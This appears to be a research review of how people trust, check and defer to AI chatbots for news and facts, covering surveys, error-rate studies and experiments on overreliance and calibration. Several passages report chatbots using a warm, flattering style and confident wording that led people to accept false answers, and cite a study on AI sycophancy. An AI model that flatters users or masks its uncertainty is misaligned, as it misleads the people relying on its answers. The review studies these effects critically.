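In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools passages from news articles and asked them to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60 per cent of the answers were wrong. A WIRED article still cited the test in July 2026.

The test is good evidence about AI search in early 2025, but it cannot give an error rate for mid-2026 because companies had replaced the models by then. The EBU study has the same problem, which its organisers acknowledged. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time they published. Hand grading by hundreds of journalists takes months, so the results of a thorough test often apply to a product that people no longer use.

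The other objection is that the Tow Center had no human error rate for comparison. This is not a serious problem, because the researchers chose passages whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so a person using Google would probably have done well. The objection applies more strongly to the broadcasters' study. The EBU concedes that all news organisations sometimes make such errors, though it adds that they have procedures for correcting them. Mixing in unlabelled answers written by journalists would have shown how often the graders found significant faults in human work. A comparison with search is also useful and can favour AI. In a test reported in Huo's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (2026), chatbots did better than search engines at not spreading foreign propaganda.

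Outdated figures can make warnings less credible. Someone who reads that chatbots get 60 per cent of answers wrong, then tries five questions and gets five correct answers, has good reason to reject the figure. If it held for those questions, this would happen only about once in a hundred tries. But a chatbot that gets one answer in ten wrong would also answer all five correctly 59 per cent of the time. The reader could therefore be right that the warning is out of date but wrongly conclude that the answers no longer need checking. People may disregard warnings partly because the warnings exaggerate, and not only because they presume that the system is right. Stating the date, model and task beside each error rate would help.

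### Are chatbots a default source of news?

Few people rely mainly on chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, based its annual *Digital News Report* on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. The report's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7 per cent in 2025, but only 1 per cent called AI their main source.

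Use was highest among young people and those who already follow the news closely. These users probably have other sources to compare with the chatbot. However, a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, so they rely on the chatbot for part of that comparison too.

Estimates of how many people use AI for news depend on what a survey counts. The Reuters Institute's podcast *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts the share at 4 per cent in the United Kingdom, the lowest of any country surveyed. Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026) reports a much higher figure from Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The lower figure covers only standalone chatbots used in the past week, so it leaves out AI summaries in search results and less frequent use.

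Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on a Pew survey from August, in which 15 per cent of US adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 per cent in 2025. Almost two-thirds never do, and 1 per cent prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) covers a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October, shortly before the midterm elections. Only 8 per cent said they were using chatbots for election information, although about half of adults use chatbots for something. Most of that 8 per cent had asked about candidates or issues.

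People may be avoiding chatbots on subjects where they expect errors, which would count against the first claim. Or they may be used to getting their news elsewhere, or have little interest in the midterms.

Chatbots are closer to being a default source for other kinds of information than for news. Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) summarises another Reuters Institute survey, a nine-country one in which 38 per cent of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11 per cent in 2024.

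### Why the click-through figures differ

In 27 of the countries in the Reuters Institute survey, 4 per cent of people say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines and 17 per cent for social media. These are shares of everyone surveyed, and only 9 per cent use chatbots for news. About 44 per cent of those users therefore say they always or often click through, though the published percentages are rounded and the true share could be anywhere from about 37 to 53 per cent.

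The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* says that 44 per cent of active users trust AI-generated news but only 4 per cent regularly click through to sources. The first figure is a share of users and the second a share of everyone, so together they don't show that users hardly ever check what chatbots tell them. Among users alone, about 44 per cent regularly click through, though they aren't necessarily the same people who trust AI-generated news.

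Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. ChatGPT users include people who use it for recipes or emails, so there is no reason to expect this figure to match the one for news.

All these figures are self-reported. People may forget what they did or give the answer that sounds responsible, so actual clicking could be lower. Chatbot users who click are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source, but their most common reason, given by 51 per cent, is wanting more detail.

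### Stated trust and behaviour

In the Reuters Institute survey, 20 per cent of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37 per cent who trust most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news is 44 per cent among people who use chatbots and 17 per cent among those who don't. The low overall figure mostly reflects non-users, since nine in ten people had not used a chatbot for news in the past week. The survey can't show whether using chatbots increases trust in them or whether people who already trust them are more likely to start using them.

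Measured trust also depends on how the survey question is worded. Simon reports that 72 per cent of people in the nine-country survey who used AI for news trusted the answers. The EBU cites BBC research in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. People may be wary of "news from AI chatbots" in general but trust the particular answers they get.

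Haner reports that 57 per cent of Americans who ever get news from AI chatbots say they at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate. Pew figures in the newsletter Plainspoke (2026) show that 29 per cent of these users find it easy to tell what is true, 36 per cent find it difficult and 34 per cent are not sure. Pew did not check the news they had read, so some of the information they doubted may have been accurate, and they will have missed some errors.

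Most people do not use chatbots for news and say they do not trust them for it. This low trust counts against the broadest version of the first claim, that nearly everyone trusts AI before knowing its error rate, but it is much weaker evidence about people who do use chatbots for news. Among people who used AI, trust hardly varied with the task. In Simon's figures, 75 per cent of those who used it for factual questions trusted the answers, compared with 76 per cent for advice and 72 per cent for news. The broadcasters found far larger differences in quality between news questions. Different people may have answered for each task, so this is only weak evidence that trust does not follow accuracy.

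The reasons people give for using AI also suggest that reliance does not closely track trust. In the same survey, 64 per cent cited faster and easier answers, while only 21 per cent said that AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. Someone who uses a chatbot because it is quick can come to rely on it by habit without rating it highly, much as people did with AI Overviews. Researchers need to record what such people do to find out whether they check the answers.

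## How users come to trust a chatbot and when they check it

People who use a chatbot every day see hundreds of its answers but learn less than we might expect about how often it is wrong. They check only some of the answers, and a run of correct ones is weak evidence of its error rate.

If a chatbot gets a share *e* of its answers wrong and a user checks *n* answers picked at random, the chance of finding no error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If one answer in ten is wrong and the user checks 30, that chance is about 4 per cent. A user who finds no error in 30 checks can therefore rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 10 per cent. Someone who checks one answer in ten needs 300 answers to make those 30 checks. Ruling out error rates above 1 per cent takes about 300 checks without an error, or 3,000 answers for the same user. At ten questions a day, that would take ten months,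 and the company may replace the model before then.

These figures assume that the user recognises every error. If someone catches only half of the errors in the answers they check, 30 checks without finding one rule out only error rates above about 19 per cent. Many people also check the answers that sound wrong to them rather than a random sample, so they may never count an error that sounds right.

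A chatbot can also be reliable on familiar questions but not on obscure ones. Suppose 27 of the 30 checked answers were about well-known films and common recipes, and three were about local tenancy rules. If all three tenancy answers were correct, that rules out only error rates above 63 per cent on that topic. But people tend to generalise. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes research by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people form beliefs about what a model knows. We might assume that a friend who is fussy about grammar also constructs sentences well, even if we have never asked, and people make the same kind of guess about chatbots.

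Users notice some errors. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month. In the previous 30 days, 81 per cent had received an answer they considered false or inaccurate, though a third of those said it happened rarely. Only 39 people never checked answers, and only 14 always did. Finding an error shows users that the chatbot makes mistakes, but not how often, because they don't know how many they missed.

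### Who checks

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded what people did when checking a chatbot's answers was easy. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. Next to each question was an answer already given by a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to see ordinary Google results or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

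Most of the 199 participants opened ordinary web pages either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63), and the other 54 did so for some. Participants were not detectably more likely to look further when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right. This is not very surprising, because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that often appear in search results, and little in the text would have shown that they were wrong.

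Trust was the strongest measured predictor of whether participants checked a chatbot's answers. Participants whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about one-fifteenth the odds of opening an ordinary web page. They were also more likely to ask the same chatbot follow-up questions, which is a poor way to catch its mistakes. Participants were somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

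Yazan and colleagues attribute this to prior trust, but they measured trust after the six questions. Someone who checked every answer could have found that half were wrong and then given chatbots a low trust rating, which would produce the same pattern. The division between people who always checked and people who never did is the firmer result because it doesn't depend on the trust questionnaire.

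People who checked answers by opening more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which websites conflict. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and sources support both 2000, for Estonia, and 2009, for France. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, and the researchers suggest this as a strategy. However, the same person did no better on questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of people who use several tools, not from the extra tools.

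Participants opened an ordinary web page for about 55 per cent of the questions, probably more often than they would at home. They knew that the extension was recording their visits, they had a search button in front of them, and many people who didn't want to install the extension had dropped out. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, where people searched for their own purposes, most searches with an AI Overview ended without a click on an unpaid link.

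### Friendly chatbots and false information

Yazan and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm one gave the same answers, but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants' odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. The researchers treat this effect as specific to wrong answers, because the increase for right answers was not statistically significant. But the two increases were almost the same size, so warmth may have made people more agreeable in general. When the researchers analysed all the answers together, chance could explain the difference. Warmth did not change how often people checked, and only seven participants mentioned it when they explained how they had decided what to trust.

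In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar tested conversational style in a pre-registered experiment with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants found the more conversational version more credible, even though some of the claims were absurd. One of these, reported in McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), an account from Penn State University, was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

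The experiment also varied how it prompted people to check answers. One group had no verification tool, and a second saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third had to click a button that checked whether evidence supported the answer. A fourth could choose whether to click it, and nearly half did. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button.

People who choose to click the button may already be more sceptical, but this is less of a problem in the group that had to click it. A more serious limitation is that the assistant gave everyone false information. A tool that made people doubt every answer would have looked just as successful, so only a test that also included true answers could show whether it helps people tell true from false. The published summaries give the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is unclear how much a conversational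 style matters compared with other influences.

The reason for the effect is also uncertain. In the journal version, Liao and Sundar propose that conversation suppresses people's usual assumption that machines lack human judgment. In an earlier conference abstract about the same experiment, they attributed the effect to social presence, the sense of dealing with another person.

### The calibration gap

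When a language model chooses between four options, it assigns a probability to each, and the probability of the chosen option tends to be higher when the choice is right. Users normally don't see this number and have to judge the answer from its text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this information about likely errors reaches users.

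In the first of two experiments, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence on two measures, calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If people are 90 per cent confident in a group of answers and 60 per cent of them are right, the error for that group is 30 percentage points. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

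| Model | Type of question | Discrimination, model's own confidence | Discrimination, users' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Users were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, while the models' confidence was much more informative. Users were also worse calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because users were too confident. With GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 29 points. It was about the same for people who thought they knew the subject well and people who didn't.

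Some of this overconfidence comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. People who usually ask easier questions would reasonably expect the models to do better. This doesn't apply to discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, because it doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong.

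In the second experiment, with another 179 people, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants picked up on expressed doubt. They were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the wording was "sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident. With GPT-3.5, a long explanation typically had 115 words and a short one 34, while a third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra words did not help participants recognise errors. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

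Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer it had given a low probability. In these cases, users' estimates were better on both measures, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Recognising a doubtful answer is of limited use to people who have only their own knowledge to fall back on, though outside an experiment they could look the answer up.

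Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why models don't express their uncertainty. Companies train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Also, once a model has given an answer, it may go on to write whatever text best fits that answer. Neither reason has been established.

UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, and the models in it are now several generations old. Newer models answer more of these questions correctly, so the level of overconfidence has probably changed. But they may not express doubt any better. Huang and colleagues found few tentative words in AI Overviews, which suggests that some systems still express little doubt.

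### Is trust entrenched?

Research on algorithm aversion suggests that users trust a chatbot less after seeing it make errors. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported experiments in which people chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's, and earned more if the forecasts were accurate. Participants who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

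Warren and colleagues found a similar reaction to a chatbot in an experiment with 5,151 Americans. Each participant read one answer about gardening, physics or medicine, rated it, and then learned whether it was correct. Among participants who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by 1.42 points on a five-point scale when the answer was wrong and rose by only 0.45 when it was right.

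This imbalance may be rational, because someone who expects a correct answer learns more from an error than from another success. But participants had seen only one answer from this chatbot. Regular users have many apparently good answers to weigh against an error, so their trust might fall less.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their own experience. Of the 187 who used language models, 68 per cent had come across a hallucination. When asked about the effect on their trust, 49 per cent reported no change, 20 per cent a slight fall and 31 per cent a large fall.

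Some participants whose trust had not changed said they had been sceptical from the beginning, so unchanged trust is not always a sign of entrenchment. Some who lost a great deal of trust seem to have lost it during the survey, which showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust", and explained that they had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts. These responses are direct evidence, though from only a few people, that some users had relied on the system before they knew it made this kind of error.

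About 11 per cent said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One participant trusted the answers completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70 to 80 per cent when they had to be right. Ryser and colleagues call this calibration. But people can be more careful when the stakes are high without knowing how often the chatbot is right, and the survey did not compare people's trust with the chatbot's accuracy.

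People's answers about checking also depend on what they are asked. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 per cent of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. Warren and colleagues found that almost everyone checks sometimes. Both can be true, because the same person may check some answers and not others.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, took 489,283 chatbot answers from two public collections of real conversations and looked at what the user wrote next. In 368,644 cases, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. In 28.7 per cent of these cases, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

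The figure excludes users who checked in another browser tab and then carried on. It could also be too high for everyday use, because one of the collections consists of conversations that users chose to make public, and they may be more likely to share a chatbot's failures. A language model labelled the users' replies. One human reviewer agreed with 89 per cent of the labels for requests for evidence and 92 per cent of those for disputes, but the researchers did not measure how many such replies the model missed.

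Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, they questioned at least 71 per cent of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14 per cent) than when they wanted help with writing (5 per cent), perhaps because faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it. This difference between conversations looks a little like the division between constant checkers and non-checkers in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. However, it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in questioning, and most of the variation was within conversations, where the same user accepted some answers and questioned others.

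These users did not accept everything, and the other studies show that trust often falls when people learn of an error. Getting them to notice an error is harder. Companies commonly rely on a general warning, but the evidence that these warnings work is poor. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research relevant to chatbots that give information for an organisation, such as an airline's customer service bot. It found few studies of these chatbots in real use, so most of its evidence comes from experiments with other AI systems.

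In one of those experiments, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were no less likely to take its diagnostic advice than students who did not. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. More specific information seems to work better. In three kinds of task, telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them find its errors and rely on it more appropriately. Blanchard and colleagues point out that almost all the studies measured whether people followed the advice, but few measured whether they doubted or checked it. This makes it hard to know why warnings fail. It is also unclear whether an organisation's name on a chatbot makes people less careful.

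### Factuality indicators

A factuality indicator gives users information about an answer, such as the model's confidence in it or its sources. Warren and colleagues tested five versions in their June 2025 experiment. Some participants saw a label for high or low confidence, either in plain text or in a more prominent bubble. Others saw a percentage, 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. The last two versions showed source icons, either alone or with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. A comparison group saw only the answer.

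Warren and colleagues varied the confidence level independently of whether the answer was right. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62. The confidence level and the correctness of the answer therefore affected their ratings about equally.

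The wrong answers were not especially subtle. One advised watering a snake plant every day, another calculated acceleration by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing, and the third recommended starting a blood pressure drug at five times the correct dose. People rated medical answers slightly lower, at 3.60, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for physics. Trust therefore varied by subject, which is some evidence against the first claim, but people were more cautious about right and wrong medical answers alike.

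The type of indicator mattered little. Text labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, but the indicators often did no better than showing nothing. These differences disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. But when participants learned an answer was wrong, their trust fell further if the chatbot had appeared confident.

The indicators had little chance to be useful in this experiment. Participants saw a screenshot of a single answer, so they could not learn over time whether high confidence usually meant a correct answer, and the researchers did not measure whether low confidence made people check. Steyvers and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because users were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's actual confidence.

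An accurate indicator could still mislead people who misunderstand it. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she did not need to.

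## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

Following good advice is sensible, so watching people accept a chatbot's answers reveals little about overreliance. If the chatbot is right nine times in ten, someone who accepts every answer and someone who checks every answer will differ on only one question in ten. Experimenters therefore have to know in advance which answers are wrong, and the surest way is to insert wrong answers deliberately.

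The experiment also needs a group that answers without AI, like Skitka's unaided students, because a person who accepts a wrong answer might have given the same one without the advice. If the advice is right on some questions, the experimenter can weigh the harm from wrong advice against the benefit from right advice.

### An assistant that is secretly right or wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The experiments had 1,372 participants, who gave 9,593 answers.

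In the first experiment, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which appeared beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

Shaw and Nave found that people working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People with access to a chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it had the correct answer and 31.5 per cent when it had the wrong one. The last two figures include the questions, nearly half of the total, on which people never consulted the chatbot. When they did consult it, they followed 93 per cent of its correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

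The 80 per cent figure makes overreliance look more common than it was. Out of every 100 questions on which the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it on about 53 and followed it on about 42, but they gave only 14 fewer correct answers than people working alone. So roughly two-thirds of the times they followed the wrong advice, they would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway. This is plausible because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that many people think of first. The remaining third is still good evidence that people follow wrong answers they could have caught.

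Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They inferred the lack of scrutiny from people's answers rather than observing it directly, so someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers by twelve points, from 65 to 77 per cent. Only part of that rise was justified. The chatbot was right about half the time, and its users did about five points better across all the puzzles than people without it. Confidence also did not detectably fall among people who had happened to receive more wrong answers.

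### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone had the chatbot except on one randomly placed question. On that question, the time limit cut accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent.

People under a time limit did not consult the chatbot more often, and there was no reliable evidence that they became less selective about its advice. The limit mostly lowered accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 80 to 71 per cent when the chatbot was right and from 20 to 12 per cent when it was wrong. Hurried users with a correct chatbot therefore did much better than unhurried people without one, which helps explain why someone with a deadline might consult a tool they only partly trust.

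The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether participants would be more careful if they were paid for accuracy. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right. These participants were better at telling the chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the other group, and followed the correct ones slightly more often.

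However, payment and feedback also improved unaided work. On the question without the chatbot, accuracy was 64 per cent in the paid group and 42 per cent in the unpaid group. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 46 per cent and 31 per cent. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the paid group and about 12 in the unpaid group. Each person answered only one question unaided, so chance could explain why the paid group's loss was larger, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made the loss smaller. The experiment also can't show which of the two mattered, because the same people received both.

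Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about three and a half times as high for participants whose trust was one standard deviation higher, and about a quarter as high for those who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test. Participants rated their trust after the task, as in Yazan and colleagues' study of checking, so their experience of the chatbot may have affected the rating.

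Need for cognition, a psychologist's term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, also gave some protection when Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments. Similarly, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a low need for cognition had the clearest link with being persuaded of all the traits on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion. But intelligence does not explain who avoided the chatbot. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who used it once or never scored almost the same on the reasoning test as those who used it more, and differed mainly in trusting AI less.

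### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave measured whether people were right or wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied whether people suspend judgment (decline to answer because they do not know enough). In five experiments, 3,132 participants each answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film. Few people write about such details online, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, usually invented an answer. Participants did not know which model they were using or how often it was wrong.

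In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions. People who could ask the model about each question declined 6 per cent. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with three recorded answers for each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked for help. This time people declined 44 per cent of the questions without AI and 3 per cent with it.

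The next three experiments also used the recorded answers, but some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, participants with AI automatically saw its answer beside each question.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
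| AI on request, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, no payment (repeat) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, payment and reminders (repeat) | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI shown automatically, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| AI shown automatically, payment and reminders | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people with AI gave about a third as many correct answers as people without it (9.2 against 27.5 per cent across the three experiments). Some of them must have answered wrongly where they would otherwise have been right, because guessing on questions they would otherwise have declined would not have reduced the number of correct answers. The researchers accepted vague answers, and two of the AI's 18 recorded answers roughly matched one on their list. A person who copied every AI answer could therefore expect to score about 11 per cent, close to what the unpaid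 participants with AI scored.

Some of the recorded answers contained clues that the model was making things up. One named Monica Bellucci as the star of a film whose lead character is played by Paola Cortellesi. But most were plausible, such as one that gave a falcon as the pet of a character who has a cat.

The effect was about as large when people had not asked for the advice, which suggests that the first four sets of results did not depend on people choosing to consult the model. The participants still knew that the advice came from an AI. The last experiment is the most relevant to search summaries, because they also appear without a request.

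Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence in one of the payment experiments. Without payment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 for people without AI and 76 for people with it. With payment, the figures were 38 and 74. Access to the model made people much more confident in answers that were usually wrong.

The researchers suggest that people need less certainty to commit to an answer when they are offered a fluent one. Their confidence results also fit a simpler explanation, that people need as much certainty as before but the advice makes them more certain. Under the payment rule, answering pays on average if the chance of being right is above 50 per cent, so someone who is 74 per cent confident should answer. On this explanation, people are mistaken to be so confident, but answering is a sensible decision given that confidence.

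Participants had some excuse for deferring to the AI. Nobody told them that the model was unreliable, and they received no feedback from which they could have learned it. Someone who had found chatbots right on most other questions had grounds to expect the same here. The questions were meant to make deferring a bad choice, and in hindsight it was. The experiments therefore show that deferring did harm, but not that it was unreasonable given what participants knew.

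The experiment had no group with a human adviser or a reference book. Anyone who looks up an answer is less likely to say "I don't know" afterwards, so the fall in such answers may not be specific to AI. The researchers also counted blank responses and random typing as declining to answer, so some of the people who declined may not have been trying very hard. With AI on the page, such people could copy an answer with little more effort.

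### A failed prediction about payment

Before the payment experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues registered the prediction that payment would make people decline more questions and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments showed the predicted weakening. Payment raised the share of declined questions by a few percentage points, by similar amounts with and without AI. In the first experiment, the rise was small enough to be due to chance in both groups.

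In the repeat experiment, payment raised the share from 32 to 41 per cent without AI and from 2 to 8 per cent with it. The increases are similar in percentage points, but the second is fourfold. In relative terms, payment had more influence on people with AI, the opposite of the prediction.

Payment also made people ask for advice slightly less often (in the repeat experiment, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3). Among participants with AI, payment raised the share of correct answers in all three experiments. So people could do better when they had a reason to, but they still answered far fewer questions correctly than the group without AI. In the last experiment, the results imply that paid participants lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions with AI and about 4 cents without it.

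### How often does the AI have to be right?

The film experiments can't show whether access to AI helps overall, because its advice was almost never right. Shaw and Nave's can. Suppose the AI is right on a share *a* of questions. Access then adds 25 points on that share and takes away 15 on the rest, so the average change in accuracy is

25*a* − 15(1 − *a*) = 40*a* − 15.

The change is zero when 25*a* = 15(1 − *a*), or *a* = 0.375. On these figures, access helps on average when the AI is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. An AI that was right on 90 per cent of questions would add 21 points.

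The break-even point depends heavily on how well people do alone. The table uses unrounded figures, so the result for the first experiment is slightly below 37.5 per cent.

| Shaw and Nave's groups | Correct alone | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
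| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

People who were trying harder gained less from good advice, so they needed a more reliable assistant to benefit. Skitka's students, a more extreme case, were already very good at watching gauges, and the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 80 per cent for their automated aid. A tool accurate enough to help a novice can therefore make an expert perform worse.

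Average accuracy can also rise while people do worse on a particular question. Suppose 1,000 people put the same ten puzzles to one assistant, which gets nine right and one wrong. Based on the figures from the first experiment, their overall accuracy would rise from 46 to 67 per cent, but the number who correctly answered the puzzle the assistant got wrong would fall from 458 to 315. They would have little reason to suspect that puzzle, since confidence in the third experiment was about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. If they compared answers, many would find that others had made the same mistake, and the agreement would wrongly reassure them.

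Shaw and Nave's puzzles are a poor test of whether AI makes people's errors more alike, because people without AI also tend to choose the same tempting wrong answer. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In its experiments, using a chatbot raised accuracy on tasks with objective answers and also made people's choices converge. Greater accuracy will bring some convergence, since there are more wrong answers than right ones, but people who still answer wrongly can make the same mistakes.

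It would be a mistake to treat the 37.5 per cent figure as a safety standard, because it rests on several assumptions. One, which is probably false, is that people would consult and follow the AI just as often if it were right more often. A review cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A more accurate AI would then make fewer errors, but people would catch a smaller share of them.

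The calculation also assumes that the AI's errors fall on questions of average difficulty. If it failed mostly on questions that people find easy, the loss from each error would be larger. A third assumption is that people without AI have nothing else to consult, but at home they could use a search engine and might do better than 46 per cent.

Finally, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If the mistakes that AI causes did three times as much damage as the ones it prevents, the equation would become 25*a* = 45(1 − *a*), and the break-even point would rise to 64 per cent. This hardly matters for a film quiz, but it could matter a great deal for drug doses, where a confident mistake may be much worse than a hesitant one.

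### Unusual questions, weak models and small stakes

The questions in both sets of experiments were designed to cause mistakes, by people in Shaw and Nave's puzzles and by the model in the film questions. Neither kind resembles an ordinary request for a recipe or a train time, so the share of wrong answers in these experiments can't be used to estimate the share in everyday use.

Newer models would also have done better on the questions about the films. Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about a character's car, but they were frequently correct on the others. This weakens the experiments as evidence of how often people now receive wrong answers, but less so as evidence of how people respond to them, since the researchers controlled the errors. People might even be less guarded with a model that is usually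 right.

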